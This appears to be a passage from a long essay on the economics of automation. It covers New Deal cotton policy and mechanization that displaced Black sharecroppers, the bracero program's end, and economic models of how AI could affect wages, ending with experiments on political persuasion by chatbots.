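The 1934 contract provided four cents for the owner and half a cent for the sharecropper for each pound of cotton that the sharecropper would have grown on idle land. If a family would have grown 1,000 pounds on that land and sold it for $100, the contract provided $40 for the owner and $5 for the family.

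| | Landlord | Sharecropper |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the crop, if they grow it | $50 | $50 |
| Government payment, if they don't | $40 | $5 |

The family loses nine tenths of its income from that land, while the landlord loses little and may even gain, because he no longer pays his share of the costs.

A landlord could make even more by getting rid of the family, because he could then keep the cropper's half cent, hire day laborers for his remaining fields and sell the entire crop himself. The contract required landlords to keep their usual number of tenants as far as possible and to let them stay in their houses, unless a tenant became "a nuisance or a menace". But Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* reports that tenants had no seats on the county committees that ran the program, and that many landlords kept their tenants' share of the money and evicted thousands of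 tenants. In 1935, lawyers at the agency in charge tried to interpret the contract as protecting individual tenants. The agency's head overruled them, and several lost their jobs.

Contemporaries blamed the Agricultural Adjustment Act for the rapid fall in the number of sharecroppers in the 1930s, but they had little statistical evidence. Depew, Fishback and Rhode tested the claim in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* and found that the cotton program played a significant part in displacing both Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black tenants who managed their own farms. Other research by Fishback and his coauthors found that farm payments did almost nothing to raise a county's retail sales, and that people tended to leave the counties that received more. Fishback's survey of such work, *How Successful Was the New Deal?*, concludes that the farm programs typically helped large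 owners and took opportunities away from tenants and laborers.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal suggested in *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of race in America, that many tenants and croppers who lost their plots had become hired farm laborers, with even less security. A count of people working in agriculture would not show this change.

The subsidy also made tractors more attractive, so it was partly responsible for some of the evictions that followed a tractor's arrival. Before 1933 a tractor could plow and plant cotton, but no machine on the market could pick it well. A planter needed many workers at harvest, so he kept families on the land all year and had little reason to buy a tractor for their spring work. Once other landlords had evicted enough families, he could hire pickers by the day instead. Government payments also gave him cash for a down payment on a tractor.

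### The flood of 1927 and the mechanization of cotton

In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black farm workers left some counties because of the flood rather than new machinery. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses their departure to study how landowners responded to losing cheap labor.

White planters had long tried to keep Black workers from leaving. They used their political power to pass laws against hiring away another planter's workers and against being unemployed. They also offered workers some protection from white violence while threatening violence themselves. After the flood, local authorities influenced by powerful planters ran the Red Cross camps, which housed 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in the three worst-affected states. Guards forced Black men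 to work and beat some of those who tried to escape. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back. Many families decided to leave anyway, and a Black newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, listed jobs in northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14 percent in a fully flooded county compared with one that didn't flood. At that rate, a county that was half Black would have become 43 percent Black. The gap was still there in 1970.

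They also used individual records that other economists had matched between the 1920 and 1930 censuses. Black residents of flooded counties were 17.8 percentage points more likely to leave their state than Black residents of other counties, while white residents were not significantly more likely to leave. Only about a quarter of people could be matched, and false matches inflate migration rates, but this should affect flooded and unflooded counties alike.

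Landowners in the flooded counties then bought more machinery. By 1940 the value of their equipment had risen well above that in similar counties that had not flooded, and the gap kept widening until 1970. The flood led to roughly one extra tractor for every 25 farms by 1940, and one for every six by 1954. Farms also grew larger, mainly in the 1950s and 1960s.

The delay makes the later figures less certain, since other events could have affected these counties over forty years. Hornbeck and Naidu checked by comparing counties near other big southern rivers with counties farther away. These riverside counties, which had not flooded, did not lose Black residents or mechanize faster. The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed because white people moved in, but planters lost workers whom they could pay very little and discourage from leaving.

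Planters had resisted the departures because the old system suited them, and they did not see the change as good luck. The price of farmland in the flooded counties might have jumped if buyers had expected mechanized farms to be more profitable, but it did not.

Picking was the last big job in cotton farming to be mechanized. Manufacturers began selling mechanical cotton pickers in large numbers only in the late 1940s, and by 1970 machines harvested nearly the whole American crop. The first wave of the Great Migration, the movement of Black Southerners to northern cities, lasted from about 1910 to 1930, so mechanical pickers played no part in it. The second and larger wave, from 1940 to 1970, overlapped with their spread. Historians still disagree about whether the machines mainly pushed workers out or replaced people who had already left. Both happened. When workers left, machines became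 worth buying, and once most planters had machines, the remaining workers had less to do and more reason to leave.

### The bracero program

A later change in immigration policy also led farmers to mechanize. The bracero program had let Mexican men work on American farms on temporary contracts. The government stopped the program at the end of 1964 so that farmers would hire more Americans and pay them better. This shut out almost half a million workers.

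Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros. If farmers had kept growing the same crops the same way, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. The data rule out a wage increase as large as predicted and are consistent with no effect on wages or employment. Farmers adopted labor-saving machines or switched to crops that needed fewer workers. California's growers of canning tomatoes, for example, picked almost all of their crop by hand in the early 1960s and harvested almost all of it by machine by the end of the decade.

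The tomato harvester was ready when the braceros left, and the result might have been different without it. Farmers who can't replace their workers with machines have to pay more, grow something else or give up. But the study is a reason not to assume that workers always benefit when labor becomes scarce. If a machine is nearly good enough, a shortage may persuade employers to buy it.

### What migrants gained, and who competed with them

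Moving north usually paid very well. The economist Leah Boustan, who wrote *Competition in the Promised Land*, estimates that Black migrants more than doubled their earnings by leaving the South. That estimate could be too high, because ambitious or skilled people may have been the most likely to leave and might have earned more anywhere. To test this, William Collins and Marianne Wanamaker linked the records of more than 5,000 Southern men in the 1910 and 1930 censuses. The men who moved had been somewhat better off to begin with, but this explained only a small part of their gains. Collins's later review, *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South* (2020), covers research on who moved and how they fared.

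Four million Black people left the South between 1940 and 1970, doubling the Black workforce in the North. Boustan estimates that without this migration, Black workers in the North would have earned about 7 percent more in 1970, while white workers would have earned about the same. Black and white workers with the same schooling often did different jobs, partly because employers wouldn't hire Black workers for the better ones. The newcomers therefore competed mostly with Black workers who had arrived earlier.

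The timing of a move also mattered. Someone who left Mississippi in 1943 reached Detroit when its war plants were badly short of workers, but someone who moved there after losing his work to a mechanical cotton picker in 1960 arrived after the city had been losing factory jobs for more than a decade. The average gain from migration combines people who left for a better job with people whose old job had disappeared, so it probably overstates how well the second group did.

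### Black farmers' loss of land

In 1920, Black farmers ran about 926,000 American farms. In 1997 the Census of Agriculture counted about 18,500, a fall of 98 percent. The total number of American farms fell by about 70 percent over the same period.

Most of the Black farmers counted in 1920 did not own their land. In the region that Hornbeck and Naidu studied, 74 percent of Black-operated farms in the 1920s belonged to someone else, while 66 percent of white farmers owned theirs. When a landlord evicted a Black sharecropper, the census counted one fewer Black-operated farm, even though the family had not owned the land. The 98 percent fall therefore reflects both the end of sharecropping and the loss of Black-owned land.

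Black families owned around 16 million acres of land at the peak, early in the twentieth century, and had lost about 90 percent of it by 1997. In *Black Land Loss: 1920–1997*, published in 2022, Dania Francis and her coauthors estimate the loss at about $326 billion, including what the land would have earned for its owners. The total depends heavily on the assumed rate of return, because earnings compound over many decades. It also includes land that the owners would have sold anyway.

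Discrimination explains part of the loss. Federal loan officers often refused or delayed credit to Black farmers, and in 1999 the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit over this treatment at a cost of about a billion dollars. Black landowners often died without a will, partly because they distrusted southern courts, and their land passed to many heirs who owned it together. A speculator who bought one distant cousin's share could then ask a judge to order the sale of the whole farm.

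Machines also put small farms at a disadvantage, whoever owned the farm. A cotton picker cost far too much for a family with forty acres. Myrdal thought Black farmers fell behind in the 1930s mainly because they depended so much on cotton, which lost its foreign markets. Even fair lenders and courts would probably not have saved most small cotton farms, but more families could have sold at a good price or borrowed enough to expand as their white neighbors did.

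### Who gained

Almost everyone who bought food gained, and poor families gained most relative to their income. Machines were only part of the reason food's share of household budgets shrank, since incomes had also risen.

Incomes in the South as a whole caught up with those in the rest of the country. In a 2001 study, Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman attribute most of this convergence to the decline of farming. Farm wages rose toward the level of other wages, and southern workers moved out of farming faster than northern workers did. Because farm work paid less than other work, this faster move raised the South's average wage relative to the North's.

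| | Farm share, before | Average pay, before | Farm share, after | Average pay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 50% | $75 | 10% | $95 |
| North | 20% | $90 | 5% | $97.50 |

Southern pay rises from 83 percent of northern pay to 97 percent, although neither farm work nor nonfarm work pays more than before. Caselli and Coleman think the falling cost of education and training allowed more people to move from farm work to other jobs.

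However, regional averages can hide what happened to individuals. A sharecropper who moved from Mississippi to Chicago no longer counted in the southern average. If he had earned less than that average, it rose when he left, whether or not he did well in Chicago.

The farmers who stayed in business eventually prospered too. In the 1930s farm families were much poorer than other families, but by 2023 the median farm household had an income of about $98,000, compared with about $81,000 for all American households. Most of that income comes from jobs off the farm, and some comes from government payments that farmers won by organizing politically. The farm figure also leaves out families that went bankrupt in the 1930s and left farming, and their descendants who don't farm.

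### Which losses AI could repeat

The mechanical cotton picker is the closest of these cases to what people fear from AI. Tractors took over much of the work of growing cotton, but families stayed on the land as long as planters needed them for the harvest. Programmers who check AI-written code are in a similar position. They could lose their jobs when a machine takes over the checking, or sooner if their employer hires someone by the hour to do it.

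People who lose their jobs to AI could also be unable to move into other work, as farm workers were in the 1930s. If AI eliminated many jobs during a recession, few employers would be hiring. Many office workers also have a mortgage in a city where the main employers are all in the same business. If those employers cut jobs at the same time, house prices would fall and moving would become harder, much as it did for farmers whose savings were in land that had lost its value.

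The collapse of crop prices is a better comparison for people who sell their own work than for employees. A freelance translator who can finish three times as many pages with AI will earn less if competition cuts the price per page by three quarters:

3 × 0.25 = 0.75

A self-employed worker whose prices fall because AI increases supply is like a farmer whose crop sells for less after a bumper harvest. An employee's pay usually falls more slowly, though she may lose her job. Most of the fall in crop prices after 1929 came from the Depression, so farm losses in those years are a poor guide to how much a new technology alone would cut anyone's income.

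The evictions under the 1933 Act resulted from how officials wrote and enforced a contract, so AI wouldn't necessarily lead to similar harm. A government could repeat the mistake if it compensated companies for cutting back and trusted them to share the money with their staff, but it could avoid this by paying the workers directly.

Discrimination is harder to set aside. Tractors didn't cause the violence in the Red Cross camps or the refusal of loans to Black farmers, and mechanization shouldn't be blamed for all the hardship of the rural South. But machines reduced planters' need for the people they mistreated. In 1927, planters went to great lengths to stop Black workers from leaving, and the threat to leave was one of the few forms of bargaining power those workers had. By the 1960s, machines were picking the cotton and that threat no longer worked. Workers whose employers can replace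 them with AI would lose the same kind of bargaining power, and those with little savings or political influence would have the least to fall back on.

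## Whether there will be other work, and at what wage

How well American farm workers did after leaving the land depended on whether other employers wanted to hire them. People who lose their jobs to AI will also need someone to want other work done, and they will have to do that work better or more cheaply than a machine, at a wage they can live on. Economists who have modeled this disagree mainly about how much work machines will eventually be able to do and how scarce computing power will be.

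### How automation and new tasks affect pay

Many economists study automation by dividing production into tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, take the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping and sales. Automation moves some of these tasks from people to machines. Other inventions create tasks that people do better than machines, such as new kinds of market research. Both changes affect the total that an industry pays its workers:

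total pay = value of output × labor share

In this model, automation always lowers an industry's labor share, because machines do more of the work. It also saves money, which raises output. Suppose an industry produces $100 million worth of goods and pays its workers $60 million, and automation then cuts the labor share from 60 to 50 percent. Total pay rises only if output grows to more than $120 million. It would be $55 million if output reached $110 million, and $65 million if output reached $130 million.

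Workers are most likely to lose from machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. New tasks raise both output and the labor share, so they always increase demand for labor.

The farm transition fits this model fairly well. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite estimates that the labor share in American agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, as farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters. Agriculture then made up about a third of the economy. Industry was growing, and its labor share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as new kinds of factory and office work appeared.

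The table shows how these changes combine in a hypothetical economy with only farms and industry, in which farming falls from a third of output to a fifth. It adds one change at a time, using the labor shares above.

| Change | Labor share of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 42% |
| Machines take over farm tasks | 37% |
| Output shifts from farms to industry | 41% |
| New tasks appear in industry | 47% |

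Farm machines alone would have reduced workers' share of income by about five percentage points. The shift toward industry, which relied more on labor, offset most of that loss, and new tasks more than offset the rest. The estimates for farming are uncertain, though. The Civil War and the end of slavery fell in the same twenty years and changed who received wages for farm work. Most farmers also worked for themselves, so the estimates depend on a judgment about how much of their income to count as pay.

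Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the same reasoning to the United States after the Second World War. The table shows how much each change added to or subtracted from total pay per person in an average year. It leaves out two small effects.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Tasks lost to machines | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth in total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

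In the earlier period, new tasks almost exactly offset the tasks that people lost, but in the later one they fell short, which cut demand for labor by about 10 percent over thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo see no recent equivalent of the new work that accompanied the mechanization of farming.

They attributed to automation any fall in an industry's labor share that changes in wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain, without observing the tasks directly. If companies gained market power and kept larger profits, this method would also count the resulting fall in labor share as automation. But the result agrees with the evidence from patents and job titles that automation has hurt employment more since 1980 than before.

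### If machines can do every task

New tasks help workers only if people do them better than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small pieces, such as reading a text or judging whether it meets a goal, and doubt that new jobs contain any new pieces. Writing instructions for AI systems became a job only recently, but it consists of describing a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before. Machines that could do all the small pieces could also do any new job made of them. This is a more exact version of Amodei's argument about cognitive breadth.

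Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can do every task people can. In their model, tasks are complements, so an economy with plenty of one and little of another gains most from more of the scarce one.

A small example shows why this matters for pay. Suppose an economy has ten tasks and ten equal groups of workers, each of which produces 10 units of one task. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the formula is:

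total output = 1 ÷ (1/task 1 + 1/task 2 + … + 1/task 10)

With 10 units of every task, total output is 1, and workers receive all of it. Machines then take over nine of the ten tasks, and all the workers move to the tenth, where they produce 100 units.

| Situation | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Machines produce 100 units of each of nine tasks | 10 | 10% | 1 |
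| Machines produce 1,000 units of each of nine tasks | 52.6 | 52.6% | 27.7 |
| The same machines can also do the tenth task | 91 | 1.1% | 1 |

In the second row, the country is ten times as rich but workers have gained nothing, because they have all crowded into one task. Once there are ten times as many machines, the tenth task limits production, and the people doing it become very well paid. When machines can do that task too, output rises by almost three quarters and workers' income falls by 96 percent.

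Wages therefore depend on a race between the range of tasks machines can do and the number of machines people build. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for every unit of labor. With no further investment, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of all tasks:

4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 1) = 0.82

With twice as much capital, that point would come at 90 percent. Beyond that point, some people do work that machines could do equally well, so they are paid no more than it would cost to use a machine for the same work. The four simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines learn new tasks.

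| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large batch of tasks soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

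With Korinek and Suh's starting values, a collapse leaves wages about 64 percent below their initial level. Meanwhile, the economy in the baseline AGI scenario grows by 18 percent a year. The last scenario resembles Allen's account of Britain, where wages recovered once investors had built enough capital to match the new technology.

These simulations are illustrations. The five- and twenty-year timelines come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess about when AGI might arrive, and people in the model can switch tasks without retraining. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group who can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else is paid what a machine would cost to do the same work.

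Wages do worse when inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as minerals or land, are scarce. If these inputs receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But if AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages can grow again after a collapse.

### Why computing costs limit wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, who earlier developed the task model with Acemoglu, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He concludes that nobody in this economy can earn more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

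Suppose an AI system needs 50 cents' worth of computing to write what a person writes in an hour, and 5 cents' worth to sort the invoices a person sorts in an hour. The AI is cheaper at both. The person still has a comparative advantage in writing, because an hour of writing saves ten times as much computing as an hour of sorting, so there is still useful work for the person to do. But an employer who can get the same writing for 50 cents won't pay more than that, so a person working 2,000 hours a year would earn at most $1,000.

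Two things could raise this limit. If customers will pay $30 an hour extra for something a person wrote, the writer can earn up to $30.50. If computing becomes so valuable for other uses that its price rises a hundredfold, the same hour of AI work costs $50, and a person can earn up to that much for it.

In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), replaceable workers earn exactly the price of AI during the transition. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues more generally that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

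Restrepo is more optimistic about workers as a group. He argues that their total earnings can't fall below what they were before AI, because if they fell further, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo compares a world of AGI with one that has no computing power at all. In the ten-task example, workers also end up with the same income they had before there were any machines. But their income still falls from its level in the third row of the table, where machines do most tasks and people earn a premium for the rest.

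Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They doubt that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo admits that his argument can fail if people in the zone have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

He also describes two ways to reach the limit. If computing power is the main constraint, companies automate gradually and total wages keep rising, although workers in particular occupations have temporary setbacks. If the main constraint is what AI can do, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. A translator might earn a high wage for years because no system could do the last part of the job, then lose that premium when a new model could.

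### Whether computing power will stay scarce

The best-known case for high wages comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in March 2024, he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs, because there will never be enough computing power to do everything at once.

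In his example, a certain amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. The computer's owner earns more from engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient.

Restrepo's limit also applies here. An AI could match the human doctor's $200 appointment with a fifth of that computing power, but that fifth would earn $400 in engineering, so the human doctor is cheaper. If companies build so many data centers that the full amount of computing power earns only $100 in any use, a fifth of it costs $20, and the doctor can't charge more than about $20.

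Smith replies that no amount of computing would make this happen. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the price of computing depends on what one more unit can earn, which may fall even while the best uses become more valuable. In Restrepo's basic model, that price settles at a constant level, and wages stop growing too. The price can keep rising if AI speeds up science, because the same computing power then produces more each year.

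Existing AI computing power is small compared with the world's workforce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts global AI capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, global AI capacity equals between ten thousand and a million brains, in a world of eight billion people. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 20 years to match eight billion brains. The comparison is very rough, because a brain does much besides work, and an AI system may need far less computing than a brain to draft a contract.

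Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect computing to stay expensive. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for some tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. But better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used for training would have.

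When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he clarified that high wages depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy or land is not, because people need those too. If AI's owners bid up the price of electricity and farmland, people could keep their jobs but be unable to afford food. He therefore favors some legal limit on the resources data centers can use. His forecast thus depends partly on a policy that governments may not adopt.

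Others who expect high wages point out that low-skilled workers' incomes rose over three centuries, even as population growth and better transport brought them into competition with millions of more capable people. But those people each took twenty years to raise and educate and could not be copied, while an AI company can copy a system as often as its computers allow.

Amodei raises a different objection to comparative advantage. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them. In the writing example, the person's hour saves 50 cents of computing. If explaining the job, checking the result and making the payment use 60 cents of computing, nobody will hire the person even at a wage of zero.

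This is a good argument against relying on AI companies as employers. People could still work for one another, as they would in Restrepo's zone, but they would need land, tools and energy they could afford.

### How bottlenecks could protect wages

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a reason to expect the final stage to take a long time. They call tasks "weak links" because production needs all of them, so the scarcest one limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

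Farming stopped being a weak link in the economy once food was plentiful. Growing still more added little, and spending moved to work that machines had not made much faster, such as teaching and nursing. If AI makes office work cheap, spending could likewise shift to work that AI can't do.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster.

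They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases, people's slow progress on the remaining tasks delays the gains.

The results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year, a step they call "heroic". The dates come from simulations of growth, so they don't directly show what will happen to wages.

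Restrepo doesn't dispute that bottlenecks can last a long time, but he argues that companies will eventually want to automate them because nothing else would add as much to output. His list of likely bottlenecks includes energy, food, science, logistics and security. People would then be left with work the economy can grow without, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics. Those jobs could be stable, but their pay wouldn't keep rising indefinitely.

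If both are right, workers could do very well for decades before wages fall. In the ten-task example, too, workers' income is highest just before machines learn the last task. So high wages during those decades would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

### Physical work

Physical jobs are the most obvious place for displaced office workers to go. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as arithmetic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's equations. In the resulting model, if automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing power, people keep doing them for a long time, and workers keep a positive share of national income.

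Employment data fit this so far. In the ADP payroll records, young people's employment has kept growing in the occupations least exposed to AI, so employers still want people for work that language models can't do. But the records don't show how well those jobs would withstand better robots.

Amodei expects AI to speed up the development of robots, and says machines already do a lot of manufacturing and will soon do much of the driving. Korinek and Suh also expect the methods behind language models to improve robots. Neither argument establishes when this will happen. Robots also have to be cheap, safe and reliable in places not designed for them, such as under an old kitchen sink.

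Even if robots improve slowly, physical jobs may pay less when more people want them. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers have office jobs and 40 do physical work. If half of the office workers lose their jobs and look for physical work, the number of people competing for it rises 75 percent, from 40 to 70. Pay will fall unless demand for physical work grows about as much.

Some new graduates may already be finding other work, but at lower pay. In the Census Bureau study, more of the graduates most exposed to AI took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

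### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers want a human being even when a machine does the job better. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but people still follow human tournaments. Thompson and colleagues make the same argument about sports, where spectators pay partly to see human athletes struggle, which no amount of computing can provide.

Restrepo thinks this applies to less work than people assume. He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the best human therapists, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. His examples are persuasive about treatment, but patients also want company and reassurance, and some may pay for those separately.

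Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They add that society's preference for people in these jobs may not last. If AI judges turned out to be much fairer than human ones, keeping the human ones would be hard to justify.

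A government could also reserve work for people by slowing automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the policy that maximizes wage growth leaves automation alone for about fourteen years and then slows it, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Letting automation continue, taxing the extra output and sharing the proceeds could make workers better off than protecting their jobs, if they had the political power to insist on it.

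The biggest difficulty is that too few jobs may depend on a human touch. Amodei doesn't deny that some tasks do, but he doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. Private health care and social assistance, where human contact probably matters more than in most industries, provided 13.7 percent of American jobs in 2025. Even if all those jobs survived and their number doubled, almost three quarters of workers would need other work.

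Both kinds of protection can disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI first takes over work whose quality a machine can measure, and that pay for such work falls toward the cost of computing. Work that is hard to measure pays well only until somebody finds a way to measure it. For example, a furniture restorer whose customers judge the finish by touch is protected only until a sensor can judge it too.

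### What economists expect

Economists who know these models still make different forecasts. On June 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal published *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, a debate between Anton Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale.

Korinek studies what happens if machines learn to do everything, and concludes that wages would collapse. Autor has spent years documenting the new work that followed earlier automation, though he doesn't think new work is guaranteed to follow. Gimbel is more concerned with the next few years. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* quotes her asking of the coming shock, "how painful is it going to be?" All three could be right, since they are talking about different periods and different levels of AI.

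In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil traces the wider debate to two disagreements, one about how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and the other about how many new jobs will appear, and how quickly. Tawil puts Korinek and Amodei among "the alarmed", Acemoglu among "the patient" and, with a qualification, Autor among "the excited".

These labels don't reliably predict what people expect to happen to jobs. The Wall Street Journal also asked 16 economists for forecasts, and Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a gain. Those expecting a loss included Acemoglu, Restrepo and Chandar himself, who worked on the ADP study and does not expect a "jobs bloodbath". The panel is too small to settle the matter, but it shows that economists who agree about productivity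 can still disagree about employment.

### Who owns the machines

If wages fall because machines can do everything, the country is still much richer, and what people can buy depends on what they own. In the last row of the ten-task table, total output is 91. Workers earn 1 and the owners of the machines receive 90. If workers owned a tenth of the machines, they would receive another 9. They would need to own about 30 percent to match the 27.7 they earned before machines could do the last task.

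Ownership mattered in the farm transition too. A farmer who owned his land and bought a tractor kept the savings, while a sharecropper whose landlord bought one could lose his home. Restrepo suggests taxing the income from computing to fund a basic income for everyone, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Amodei favors progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to block such policies, which would be easier to pass while workers still have bargaining power.

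Labor's share of U.S. national income has fallen from roughly 60 percent in the early 2000s to roughly 54 percent, judging by the decline that Autor and his colleagues report.

Much of that decline happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that demand for labor had stopped keeping pace with productivity by the late 1990s, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and that total pay per person hardly grew between 2000 and 2017. Industrial robots, competition from imports and the growing market power of large companies are possible causes. The figure also depends on how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labor and capital.

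A falling labor share also doesn't mean wages are falling. If national income doubles from $100 to $200 and the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent, workers' total pay rises from $60 to $90. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor to work out when AI would have this effect. The labor share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. If that share were a third, the threshold would be 3, and at any elasticity between 1 and 3 workers would earn more while receiving a smaller share of income.

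AI may have started to reduce the labor share, but economists can't tell from the national figure alone, because the share was already falling. They would have a stronger case that AI was responsible if the share fell fastest in the industries that used AI most, and only after those industries had adopted it.

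## Why it matters that AI can persuade

Taxing the owners of AI, slowing automation or paying displaced workers would all require political decisions, as the decline of farm work did. Tractor manufacturers advertised and lobbied, but they had to hire people to make their case because the machines couldn't. A company, party or government can now have chatbots argue with millions of people at once, including about what to do when AI takes their jobs. The decline of farm work could therefore be a poor guide to the politics of AI, even if it is a good guide to AI's effect on jobs.

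### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. It tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. When the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved about 8.3 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

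A study in *Nature* the same week tested chatbots that argued for candidates before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot favoring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the larger effect to the pro-Trump chatbot and puts the smaller one at 2.3 points, but both accounts describe a modest shift.

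The effect was much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, about 10 points for people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten participants in those countries said they had changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before.

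Newer experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

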